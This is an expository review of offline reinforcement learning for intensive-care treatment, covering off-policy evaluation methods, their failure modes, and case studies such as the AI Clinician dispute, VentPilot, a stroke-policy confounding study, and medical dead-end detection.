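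The main results are harder to trust. Xu and colleagues estimate that mortality for ventilated patients would be 12.4% under their policy, compared with 18.3% under clinicians. For sepsis, they estimate 14.25%, compared with an interval of 22.1% to 24.8% for clinicians. But the 95% interval for the 14.25% estimate starts at 14.6%, above the estimate, which suggests an error in one of the numbers. These figures also depend on the program's own predictions of future reward, so inflated predictions would make the policy appear to save lives.

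Using the gaps as inputs also makes a program depend more on the doctors' habits. In the 1,000 patients of the first example, a program with a marker for missing tests would learn, correctly, that an untested patient has only a 7% chance of a high lactate. If a new policy then cancelled tests, the program would still predict a 7% chance for the patients who went untested because of the policy. medDreamer uses the information in the timing, so it is more vulnerable to changes in timing than a method that carries old values forward and ignores that information. All of medDreamer's evaluations used records made on the clinicians' schedule.

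### Simulated patients in continuous time

A simulator built from records might show what happens when the schedule does change. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, provide a set of simulators in which time runs continuously. Each one combines simple equations for the body's behaviour with a neural network that corrects them to fit the records of a MIMIC-III sepsis patient. Given a state $x$ and a treatment $u$, it predicts the state after any interval $\Delta$:

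$$x_{t+\Delta} = F(x,u,\Delta) + W, \qquad W \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \Delta\,\sigma^2 I)$$

The variance of the random term $W$ is proportional to the interval, so a patient's condition is less certain after eight hours than after one. A policy can therefore err by waiting too long, a mistake that a simulator with fixed steps can't represent properly.

Wang and colleagues built 770 such patients and held back 70 for testing. They compared policies that act at fixed intervals with policies that choose their own timing. They trained some policies on a model of the whole population, some on a group of similar patients, and some on the simulator of the patient to be treated. The table gives the average organ-failure (SOFA) score, where lower is better, and the share of time with lactate below 4 mmol/L.

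| Policy learned from | Timing | Average SOFA | Time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | Fixed | 7.96 | 89.2% |
| Whole population | Free | 7.45 | 89.4% |
| Similar patients | Fixed | 7.23 | 91.5% |
| Similar patients | Free | 7.16 | 88.4% |
| The same patient | Fixed | 6.41 | 97.5% |
| The same patient | Free | 6.20 | 96.0% |

Free timing lowered the organ-failure score in every pair, but by at most half a point, compared with a standard deviation between patients of 1.6 to 2.0. It made lactate levels slightly less safe in two of the three pairs. Each policy comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance. Tailoring the policy to the patient had a larger effect, but no ward could achieve the results in the last two rows, because a new patient has no finished record from which to build a simulator.

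A second set of simulators, for low blood pressure, gave equally mixed results in ten test patients. Free timing raised the time with adequate pressure from 78% to 96% for policies learned from the same patient, but lowered it from 77% to 62% for those learned from similar patients. The same team's test on a simulator of one sepsis patient had suggested a far larger benefit. Although that test used a different limit and a stricter measure of success, the results from 70 patients are a better guide to how much free timing is likely to help.

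Gaps in the records also affect these simulators. Each is fitted to the measurements staff took, and staff measured patients less often when they seemed well. Its predictions for long periods without measurements therefore rest mostly on periods when a doctor had judged it safe not to measure. A policy that tests less often would rely on those predictions for patients whom a doctor would have checked.

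## Judging a policy without treating anyone

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform, using records of patients whose doctors chose treatments without it. Researchers can weight the patients who happened to receive what the policy recommends so that they represent everyone, or they can model the outcomes of all patients and use the model to estimate the policy's results. Both approaches assume positivity and no unmeasured confounding, and timing errors in the test data distort both.

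### Weighting the patients who match

Importance sampling gives patient $i$ a weight that compares how likely her treatment was under the new policy $\pi$ and under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

A deterministic policy recommends exactly one action in each state, so a patient who received anything else, even once, has a weight of zero. With $R_i$ for the patient's return and $n$ for the number of patients, the ordinary and the weighted estimates are

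$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w_i R_i, \qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i R_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

In an invented example, 50 patients each face two treatment decisions. Half are moderately ill, and doctors follow the policy's recommendation for them 50% of the time at the first decision and 80% at the second. The chance of following it at both is 40%, so 10 of the 25 patients match the policy, each with a weight of $1/0.4 = 2.5$. For the 25 severely ill patients, the chances are 10% and 80%, so two match, each with a weight of $1/0.08 = 12.5$. All ten matching moderately ill patients survive, as does one of the two matching severely ill patients. Survival among the 12 matching patients is 92%, but the weighted estimate is $(10 \times 2.5 + 12.5)/50 = 75\%$. The weighted estimate is fairer because severely ill patients make up half the ward but only two of the 12 matching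 patients.

The price is precision. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which comes to 6.7 here, so the 12 patients are worth fewer than seven equally weighted ones.

There is also a 12% chance that none of the 25 severely ill patients matches. The ordinary estimate of survival would then be 50%, because it counts the missing half of the ward as zeros. The weighted estimate would be 100%, because it assumes the missing patients are like the others. The ordinary estimate is right on average over many samples, but it varies so much between them that it is rarely usable. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports ordinary estimates from sepsis records that were many orders of magnitude outside the range of possible returns, which was −100 to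 +100. The weighted estimate can't leave that range because it is an average of real outcomes, and this makes it look more trustworthy than it is.

$\pi_b$ has to be estimated, and errors in the estimate multiply too. If doctors follow the recommendation 80% of the time in some group of patients and the model's estimate is 75%, each patient in that group whose treatment matches the recommendation for 18 decisions gets a weight $(0.80/0.75)^{18} \approx 3.2$ times too large. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) describes the common precaution of mixing the estimated behaviour policy with a 5% chance of a random action. With 25 actions, no estimated probability can then fall below 0.002, so no single decision can multiply a weight by more than 500, but the mixing makes every weight slightly wrong.

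### Ten thousand patients, 18 decisions

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients with 18 decisions each, as in the AI Clinician's 72 hours, and wants to test a deterministic policy. Suppose also that the policy and the doctors agree independently at each decision, with the same probability every time, so that all matching patients have equal weight. If 20% of them die, the results are:

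| Agreement at each decision | Patients who match throughout | 95% interval for mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | None |
| 80% | 180 | ±5.8 points |
| 90% | 1,501 | ±2.0 points |
| 95% | 3,972 | ±1.2 points |

At 50% agreement, the hospital would need about 26 such databases to expect one matching patient. At 80% agreement, true mortality could plausibly be from 14% to 26%. If the hospital would accept a policy that lowers survival by up to two percentage points, it has too few records to tell whether this policy stays within that limit. Narrowing the interval to two points either side of the estimate would take about 85,000 patients.

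Real records can be worse than this. Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy with 750 states and 25 actions and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero. They also tested a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, which is as close to practice as a deterministic policy can get, and only 167 patients matched it. The patients who matched either policy had short stays, which involve fewer decisions and so fewer chances for the doctors to depart from the policy. Stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals for patients who matched the learned policy and six for those who matched the common-action policy, compared with 13 in the whole data set.

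### Why a policy of few changes seems easy to test

In most four-hour periods, doctors leave most treatments unchanged. A policy that rarely changes treatments will therefore often match their decisions, so its effective sample size should be larger. This seems to be a practical advantage of sparing policies, although the matches aren't spread evenly over patients.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 8,000 are stable and 2,000 unstable, and the policy never changes treatment. Doctors leave treatment unchanged at 95% of decisions for stable patients and 70% for unstable ones. About 3,180 patients then receive treatment that matches the policy at every decision, but only three of them are unstable. Assume also that 5% of stable patients die either way, while mortality among unstable patients is 40% under the doctors and 60% if nobody adjusts their treatment. Overall mortality is then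 12% under the doctors and would be 16% under the policy, but it is about 5% among the patients whose treatment matches the policy.

Correct weights make the problem visible but do not solve it. Each stable patient who matches has a weight of 2.5 and each unstable one a weight of 614, so the effective sample size is about 80. The evidence on whether it is safe not to intervene with unstable patients comes from just three people. They may not even be typical of unstable patients, because a doctor who chose not to intervene 18 times in a row probably had a reason. A study of a policy that recommends few interventions should therefore examine who the matching patients are as well as count them, and report the effective sample size separately for its sickest patients.

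### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids the need for patients who match throughout. It works backwards through the decisions as Q-learning does, but calculates the value of the policy under test instead of searching for the best action. It starts with a guess $Q_0$, usually zero everywhere, and repeatedly fits a new function to the records:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_Q \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \left[\, r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_k(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]^2$$

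When the values settle, the estimate for the policy is the average over the patients' first states:

$$\hat V_{\text{FQE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_{i,1})\, Q(s_{i,1},a)$$

Suppose the policy waits at noon and starts norepinephrine at four o'clock if blood pressure is low. In the records, 60% of the patients who waited had recovered by four, and 90% of those survived. The other 40% had low pressure, and 75% of those who then got norepinephrine survived. The policy's estimated survival rate is $0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 84\%$. Patients whose pressure was low at four but who didn't get the drug departed from the policy at that point, but their records still help to estimate the 60% and the 40%.

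FQE needs no estimate of the behaviour policy, and Frost and Harris chose it for their insulin data because that policy was unknown and complex. It does need a state that contains the relevant history and a function flexible enough to represent the true values. FQE joins the start of one patient's stay to the end of another's, which is valid only if the two patients were in the same condition at the point where the stays are joined. It also produces an estimate even where doctors never did what the policy recommends. If the policy withholds norepinephrine in deep shock and every such patient in the data received it, the network extrapolates from less sick patients who went without it and mostly survived. With importance sampling, the weights at least show some sign of this problem, whereas the interval around an FQE estimate can be narrow even when the data include no patients treated as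 the policy recommends.

FQE is still much better than using the Q-values that a program learned while choosing its policy, which are high partly because the program chose the actions with the highest estimates. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, compared the two in about 450 training runs on data from stroke patients and found that the learned Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's estimates. Rhee also cites an earlier comparison by Tang and Wiens, in which FQE ranked policies almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) and the learned Q-values did poorly (below 0.3).

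### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses the matching patients to correct it. Working back from the last decision, with $\rho_t = \pi(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)$, it calculates for each patient

$$\hat V^{\text{DR}}_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left[\, r_t + \gamma \hat V^{\text{DR}}_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t) \right]$$

The bracket is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. Suppose there is a single decision, the policy withholds a drug, and the model predicts 90% survival without it. Doctors withheld the drug from 200 of 1,000 similar patients, and 160 of those 200 survived (80%). Each of these 200 patients has a weight of 5, so the average correction is $\frac{200}{1000} \times 5 \times (0.80 - 0.90) = -0.10$, which lowers the estimate from 90% to 80%.

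The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer if either the weights or the model is correct. In the example, the model is wrong, but the weights are correct, so the correction removes the model's error. When the model is correct, the differences between its predictions and the actual outcomes average out to zero, so wrong weights do no harm. If the weights in the example were also wrong, at 4 instead of 5, the estimate would be 82%.

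The doubly robust estimate can be right if either the model or the weights are right, but a hidden cause of both treatment and death makes both wrong. If doctors withheld the drug from the 200 patients who looked best, 80% is the wrong figure for the other 800, and neither the model nor the weights can reveal the error. Over 18 decisions, the ratios $\rho_t$ also multiply, so the correction becomes as erratic as importance sampling. Normalising the weights reduces the swings but lets more of the model's error into the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues saw this in their sepsis data. Their model estimated a value of about 70 for the learned policy, although with their discount factor a value of about 50 already meant that nobody died during a stay of average length. The weighted doubly robust estimate used that model and put the learned policy ahead of the doctors. A weighted estimate without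 the model showed no clear advantage for the learned policy, and never treating anyone scored highest.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to compare the AI Clinician with the clinicians. They also plotted the scores of a policy that gave no fluids or vasopressors. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out that this zero-drug policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models, which can't be true of patients with sepsis.

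They blamed the evaluation method. When a very sick patient dies despite full treatment, the death counts against the clinicians. The method gives her case almost no weight when scoring a policy that would have treated her differently, so her death hardly affects that policy's score. A policy can therefore score well by recommending different treatments from the doctors' for the patients most likely to die.

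Jeter and colleagues couldn't get the original code at the time, so they rebuilt the method. They used hourly steps and 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III who had received both fluids and vasopressors. Of these patients, 40% died. The best policy's estimated value corresponded to a mortality of about 30%. Yet for one patient whose stay they plotted, the policy recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour stretch in which mean arterial pressure was often below 65 mmHg.

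Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, replied within weeks in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that weighted importance sampling evaluates a zero-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, but denied that this explained their result. A policy that scored well because of healthy, untreated patients would mostly recommend no treatment, they argued, whereas theirs gave more vasopressor than doctors did. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the patients in the training data had received the recommended action. Finally, they objected that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on a subset of patients and picked out a single case.

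The objection about the single case is fair, but the rest of the defence is weaker. The patients who match a policy can be unrepresentative whatever the policy recommends, as the short stays in Gottesman and colleagues' data show. A frequency of 5% is reasonable support for one decision, but the table above shows how few patients match 18 decisions even at 50%. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that simulated stays in their model had a mortality of 22.47%, close to the real figure of 22.5%. Those simulated patients followed the clinicians' policy, for which the records are plentiful, so the agreement is little help in judging the AI Clinician's own recommendations. The published comparison therefore couldn't establish whether the policy was better or worse than the doctors, and the developers wrote that the system was nowhere near ready for bedside use.

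Three of them had helped to write the 2018 analysis that found 25 usable patients out of 3,855, and they also contributed to *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019). The guidelines recommend asking whether the program had all the variables that doctors used, how large the effective sample was, and whether the policy would behave as intended on future patients. They conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice, because evaluation works best for policies close to it. Such refinements include dropping treatments that doctors already omit in similar patients, but not withholding vasopressors from patients who nearly always get them.

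Five years later, *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of treatment policies and found that, despite the guidelines, research groups still used different estimators, rewards and ways of describing patients, which made their results hard to compare. Many studies also left out simple baselines, such as a random policy or one that predicts what a doctor would do. The team ran more than 17,000 evaluations on the usual MIMIC-III sepsis data, with death in hospital as the outcome. They first removed patients with gaps in their records and dropped a variable that revealed part of the treatment the policy was supposed to choose. The ranking of the algorithms changed with the estimator and the reward, and under some combinations a random policy beat the learned ones.

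A random baseline is easy to add and gives a convincing check on an evaluation method. If the method gives a high score to random doses of norepinephrine, its high scores for other policies mean little. Reporting several estimators also helps. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy* gives four for each policy: simulated stays in a learned model, FQE, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate. Disagreement between them is a clear warning that some may be unreliable, but all four use the same records and would share any hidden confounding.

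### Better outcomes when care matches the policy

Some studies skip these estimators and, like Tan and colleagues, relate outcomes to how far each patient's treatment was from the policy's recommendation. A plot of mortality against the difference in dose is often U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the doctor gave the recommended dose. On its own, this pattern does not show that patients would do better if doctors followed the policy.

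Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. All three curves had a similar U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. The no-treatment curve reflects only the higher doses that sicker patients get. The other two curves resembled it because researchers usually divide doses into quartiles, and most doses are tiny compared with the largest. Unless a policy recommends the top level, its recommendation is therefore close to zero on the plot's scale.

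This distinction matters for VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, which Lee and colleagues published in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. They trained it by offline reinforcement learning and built in the preferences of intensive care doctors. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) describes the study's 4,296 adults: 3,002 for development, 283 for testing at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 for testing at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo.

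Several extra days off the ventilator would be a large benefit, though the larger effect comes from the smaller group. Finding an effect in the same direction in two countries makes a chance result less likely. It doesn't rule out the possibility that patients with an easier course need fewer unusual settings and therefore match the recommendations more closely, which would happen in any hospital. The comparison was weighted to correct for measured differences between patients, but a doctor may have chosen a setting because of something the data captured badly.

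Lee and colleagues also used FQE, which gave VentPilot a higher estimated value than the clinicians. Nonalgorithmic points out that this estimate is in units of the study's reward and isn't the source of the 5.0 days. Both analyses start from the same observed care, so an unrecorded difference between patients could bias both. No patient had yet received treatment guided by VentPilot, and its developers call for further clinical evaluation.

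### A gain that disappeared

Rhee's stroke study demonstrates in the most detail how FQE can produce a false gain. It isn't about intensive care and involves only two decisions per patient, but it has far more patients than most sepsis studies. Rhee used the records of 44,894 people from 20 South Korean hospitals and trained policies to choose among six combinations of drugs, most of them to prevent clots. The reward was based on patients' disability three months after the stroke, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

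Rhee suspected that this reward mostly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. To check, he trained a model to predict each patient's disability score $y$ from characteristics recorded before treatment, $x_0$, and rewarded only the difference:

$$r = -\frac{y - \hat f(x_0)}{6}$$

With the adjustment, a patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends up with a 3 earns +0.17. Without it, she would earn −0.5, less than a mildly ill patient would earn after doing worse than expected and ending up with a 2. The table gives the estimated advantage of the learned policy over the doctors.

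| Outcome | Original reward | After subtracting the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at 3 months | +0.0069 (p = 0.048) | +0.0033 (p = 0.132) |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 (p = 0.0002) | +0.0025 (p = 0.291) |
| Disability at 1 year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 (p = 0.001) | −0.0004 (p = 0.843) |

The subtraction takes the same amount from a patient's reward whichever drugs she gets, so it can't change the true difference between two policies tried on the same patients. A real advantage should therefore have remained. The most likely explanation is that FQE's network had not fully separated the effect of severity from that of treatment, so its estimate for the policy included outcomes that were due to milder strokes. Rhee calls this "reward-embedded confounding".

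The three-month comparison is imperfect because the original reward also included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which the adjusted reward dropped. The one-year comparison is cleaner because its two final rewards differ only in what they subtract, and there the advantage disappeared completely. A separate analysis without reinforcement learning found no significant reduction in repeat strokes for any of the treatments compared.

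Even the original gains were tiny. One point of disability is worth 0.167 on this scale, so the largest gain is 8% of a point. The low p-values come from 15 refits on overlapping sets of the same patients, so they reflect how stable the estimate was more than how well it would hold for new patients. Rhee also calculated an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result away. The policy with p = 0.0002 had a high E-value, 18.37, but he derived it from the gain divided by its standard error, so even a trivial gain gets a high E-value if the estimate is stable enough.

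Importance sampling was not useful because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients. Rhee attributes this to rare treatments, because doctors gave one combination to 59% of patients and another to under 2%. The length of the sequence can't be the reason, since it had only two decisions.

Based on this experience, he recommends that researchers report FQE, check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients, test for hidden confounding, subtract predicted prognosis from the reward, repeat the analysis with a method other than reinforcement learning, and see whether the findings hold in subgroups. The AI Clinician paper doesn't report FQE, but it is slightly unfair to fault it for this, since the paper that researchers usually cite for FQE appeared a year later. His own study misses the 10% threshold, as he acknowledges, and few intensive care studies with 18 decisions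 would meet it.

The prognosis check should become routine for policies of few interventions. Patients who need little treatment tend to do well, so a reward that reflects severity will tend to make a policy that treats little look better than it is. The check requires almost nothing beyond a prediction model, which most groups already have. It can't detect confounding by factors missing from the records.

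### Policies that are easier to judge

One way to make evaluation more reliable is to design policies that stay closer to what doctors already do. Gottesman and colleagues suggest recommending more than one action per state. Suppose that doctors choose treatment A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time in every state, and that there are again 10,000 patients with 18 decisions each. A policy that always picks A has an effective sample size of about 1. One that picks A and B with equal probability has 180, and one that keeps the doctors' own two-to-one ratio has about 1,500. But the resulting estimates apply only if doctors following the policy choose between A and B in those proportions. If they always took the less invasive option, the policy would be deterministic again and the effective sample size would fall to almost nothing.

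*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) restricts how much a policy can change treatment at once. The study covers 1,118 admissions of Covid-19 patients to Dutch intensive care units, with hourly decisions about two ventilator settings: the oxygen concentration, and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. It divides both settings into levels and lets the policy change each setting by at most one level per decision. It also limits when the policy can recommend stopping ventilation. The one-level limit prevents abrupt changes, which matters for unstable patients. But it doesn't limit the number of changes, so raising a setting by three levels takes three interventions.

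The same team also tested whether a policy's good score depended on one particular reward. Their reward combined a short-term part, based on how well the lungs exchanged gas, with a final part, based on survival, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. Nobody knows how much each part should count, so they trained models under six weightings, from 0.25 to 8, and evaluated each policy under the five it hadn't been trained on, a method they call cross off-policy evaluation. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good at first, and 44% of those did poorly when the weighting changed.

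This filter is useful, and the 44% is a reason for caution about any study that reports a single reward. About 9,600 policies still passed, and with so many candidates and so few patients, some will have passed by luck. All six weightings also use the same patients, so if confounding by indication inflates a policy's score under one weighting, it may well do so under all six.

Roggeveen and colleagues propose a further measure, delta-Q, for finding the moments when a policy and a doctor differ most. It is the Q-value of the policy's action minus that of the doctor's action:

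$$\Delta Q = Q(s,\pi(s)) - Q(s,a_{\text{doctor}})$$

They suggest that a sudden change in delta-Q could alert staff. That seems a sensible way to pick out cases for a clinician to review, but using delta-Q as evidence that the policy is better would be circular, because a policy that always chooses the action with the highest Q-value can never have a negative delta-Q, however bad its recommendations are.

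## How a learned policy could harm patients

A policy with a good estimated value can still give some patients dangerous advice. Researchers who have looked at individual recommendations have found some for treatment that a patient didn't need and others to withhold treatment from patients in danger.

### Aggressive advice based on six patients

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code, using 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III. They selected patients for whom the policy recommended far more treatment than doctors usually gave, or for whom the model predicted a far better outcome than the real one. They then simulated each patient's stay under the policy, for up to 20 four-hour steps, and compared it with the vital signs and clinical notes from the actual stay. When something looked implausible, they searched the whole data set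 for the cause.

One patient was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Most of her measurements were normal, but a scan had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and doctors were giving her drugs to remove it. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors most often gave patients in her state 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. The recommended fluid could have made her lungs worse. In reality she went home five days after the operation.

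The advice was based on the six times doctors had chosen the recommended action, out of 632 occurrences of her state in the training data. All six patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who got the most common treatment. If the true survival rate were 92% under both treatments, there would still be a 60% chance of all six surviving. The AI Clinician's designers had excluded actions seen fewer than five times, so this one was narrowly included.

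Such advice was common. In the 100 states where the recommended action had the least support, doctors had chosen it 1.5% of the time on average, or about six times per state, compared with 35.7% for the most common action. In 99 of these states, the most common action included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87 of them, and a large dose in 49. The 100 states accounted for 26% of the transitions in the training data.

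Pessimistic algorithms would rule out much of this advice. Trajectory inspection can reveal other flaws, but it covers few patients because somebody has to read the notes. The search for surprising treatments is also designed to find only overtreatment, so reviewers would notice a policy that wrongly withheld a drug only if its predicted outcomes were suspiciously good.

Sudden dose changes are another danger. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which describes a simulated decision problem built from patient records, warns that abrupt changes in vasopressor dose can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. A policy based only on the patient's current state may make many such changes. Penalising each intervention can encourage them. If every rate change carries a penalty of 0.2, weaning a patient off the drug in five steps adds up to a penalty of 1.0, while stopping it at once adds only 0.2.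 Limiting the size of each change, as Roggeveen and colleagues did for ventilator settings, prevents the sudden stop but could also slow an urgent increase.

### Leaving intensive care on a vasopressor

The second patient that Ji and colleagues examined had collapsed because of a large tumour in his lung. He was alive after 90 days in all five simulated stays, two of which ended within the first four hours. The policy gave him little fluid or vasopressor, neither of which could have cured the cancer. In reality, he died after he, his family and his doctors agreed to stop aggressive treatment.

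The early endings come partly from censoring, where the records stop before the outcome is known. The AI Clinician's data cover at most 20 steps, and many patients are still in intensive care at the last step. The researchers who prepared the data added a final transition to survival or death at 90 days, as if each patient had left the unit at that moment. The model's state doesn't include the time since the start, so the model spreads these artificial endings over the whole stay.

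Suppose a critical condition occurs 1,000 times in the data, and 100 of these are the last recorded step of a stay. The model then gives a simulated patient in that condition a 10% chance that the stay will end at each four-hour step. If the condition would otherwise persist for a day, the chance that the stay ends during that day is $1 - 0.9^6 = 47\%$. If most of the 100 real patients later survived, most of these endings count as successes in the model.

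The reward is +100 for survival, whatever drugs the patient is on when the stay ends, so the policy gains nothing by weaning a patient off vasopressors before discharge. In simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% of patients were on a vasopressor at the end and 31.2% were on a large dose, compared with 4.9% and 2.6% in the corresponding stays in the training data. Even among survivors whose records stopped at the 20-step limit, only 10.3% were on a vasopressor at the end. The four-hour bins probably contributed to these figures, because a patient who got the drug only briefly at the start of the last bin appears to have left while still on it.

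In defending the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues compared the average length of simulated and real stays, but averages can hide the error. Ji and colleagues point out that it is much clearer in the full distribution of lengths. The error matters for any policy that aims to intervene less, because a simulated stay that ends too early also has too few interventions.

A better design would treat unfinished stays as unfinished and require a period off vasopressors before discharge. These changes would not have helped the man with lung cancer, because the state didn't include his diagnosis and the reward counted only survival, even after the aim of his care had changed to comfort.

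### Waiting until recovery is unlikely

A policy that is penalized for every intervention is more likely to treat too little, because the penalty applies at once while the benefit may come much later. Suppose three doses of a drug on the first day prevent ten deaths in every 100 patients, all about ten days later, and each dose carries a penalty of 0.005. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the benefit shrinks from 0.10 to 0.009. If the doses are eight hours apart, their discounted penalties total 0.014. The policy therefore withholds the drug, and ten more patients in every 100 die. Without discounting, the benefit would be nearly seven times the total penalty.

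As in the earlier example, small losses from delaying norepinephrine can add up even when the patient doesn't visibly get worse. Suppose a patient in early shock has an 80% chance of survival if she gets norepinephrine. Each four hours without it brings a 2% risk that her organs fail beyond repair, and otherwise her condition stays the same. If they fail, her chance of survival is 10% with the drug and 9% without it.

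Waiting once lowers her chance of survival by $0.02 \times (0.80 - 0.10) = 0.014$. A policy with a per-step slack of 0.02 allows this loss, so it waits, and it waits again at the next decision because she looks no different. After a day, 11% of such patients have suffered irreversible organ failure. Even if every patient then gets the drug, survival is eight percentage points lower than with immediate treatment. Once a patient's organs have failed, the drug changes her chance of survival by only 0.01, which is also within the slack, so the policy never treats her.

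A plot by Jeter and colleagues suggests that learned policies can leave low blood pressure untreated for long periods. However, the policy they plotted came from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician that had no penalty on interventions.

### Flagging medical dead ends

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, try to identify treatments to avoid instead of the best treatment. They define a dead end as a state in which the patient will die whatever anyone does. Their method learns two sets of Q-values without discounting. One scores death as −1 and everything else as 0, and the other scores recovery as +1 and everything else as 0. For the first,

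$$-Q_D^*(s,a) = p_1 + p_2 + p_3$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to a dead end, $p_2$ is the probability of immediate death, and $p_3$ is the probability that the patient avoids both but still dies later, despite the best possible care. The total is therefore the lowest achievable probability of death after that action. A policy is "secure" if

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

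For example, if at least 80% of patients would die after a treatment even with the best later care, the policy is allowed to choose it at most 20% of the time. In practice, the program gives a treatment a red flag when the estimated probability of death is at least 25% and the probability of recovery is at most 75%. A yellow flag uses looser thresholds of 15% and 85%. The program also flags the patient's state if the median treatment crosses these thresholds.

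The researchers tested the method on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using four-hour bins and the usual 25 actions. A day before death, it red-flagged just over 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. In the test group of 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, that is about 34 correct flags and 16 false ones. Red flags lasting more than eight hours separated the two groups much better, occurring in about a third of those who died and 0.5% of survivors.

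Persistent flags thus predict death well, but they don't establish that treatment caused it. Patients' estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doses of fluid and vasopressor rose steeply. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the treatments may have contributed. Confounding by indication could produce the same pattern, since doctors raise doses when patients deteriorate. The researchers reply that survivors and non-survivors looked alike before the flag. Some of that similarity follows from the definition of the first flag, since no patient in either group could have crossed the thresholds before it.

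The method is poor at catching harmful delays in treatment. It can flag giving nothing, which is one of the 25 actions, but its score assumes the best possible care afterwards. For the patient in early shock, the lowest achievable probability of death is 20% if norepinephrine starts now and 21.4% if it starts in four hours. Both choices get a yellow flag rather than a red one. The red flag appears only after her organs have failed, when the probability of death is at least 90% under any treatment. Basing the score on the policy's own later choices, as Tang and colleagues do for their lists of acceptable actions, would work better. If the policy is going to wait another day, her probability of death is 28%, which is enough for a red flag.

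*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) compares the problem to putting off the repair of an ageing machine part until it breaks. Its version of the method scores each treatment by the average of its worst predicted outcomes. This flagged dead ends an average of ten hours earlier than the original method and detected 20% more of them. Part of this gain arises because the average of the worst outcomes can't be better than the overall average, so with the same thresholds the flags come at least as early for all patients, including those who would have survived.

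A flag could also do harm if doctors took it as a reason to give up on a patient. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using their method alone to deny a patient treatment.

### Copying the withdrawal of treatment

Many intensive care patients die after doctors and families decide to stop life support and keep the patient comfortable. Their records may show a very high lactate followed by a falling vasopressor dose, with nothing to indicate that the aim of care has changed. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) argue that a program can learn from such stays to give less treatment as lactate rises, which they call "toxic mimicry".

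MedDT and HCT-RL are two neural networks trained on MIMIC-III sepsis records. MedDT imitates doctors and uses the patient's earlier doses as an input. HCT-RL doesn't see earlier doses and learns with a version of conservative Q-learning. MedDT looked better by the usual measures. Its predictions of the doctors' doses had a much smaller squared error (0.0098 compared with 0.0742), and fitted Q-evaluation gave it a slightly higher value (65.3 compared with 63.4).

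Ren and Liao then set every patient's lactate to each of 15 values, from two standard deviations below the mean to five above, and left everything else unchanged. As lactate rose, MedDT's average treatment fell to about 15% below its starting level before partly recovering. HCT-RL's treatment rose at every step, as sepsis guidelines would suggest.

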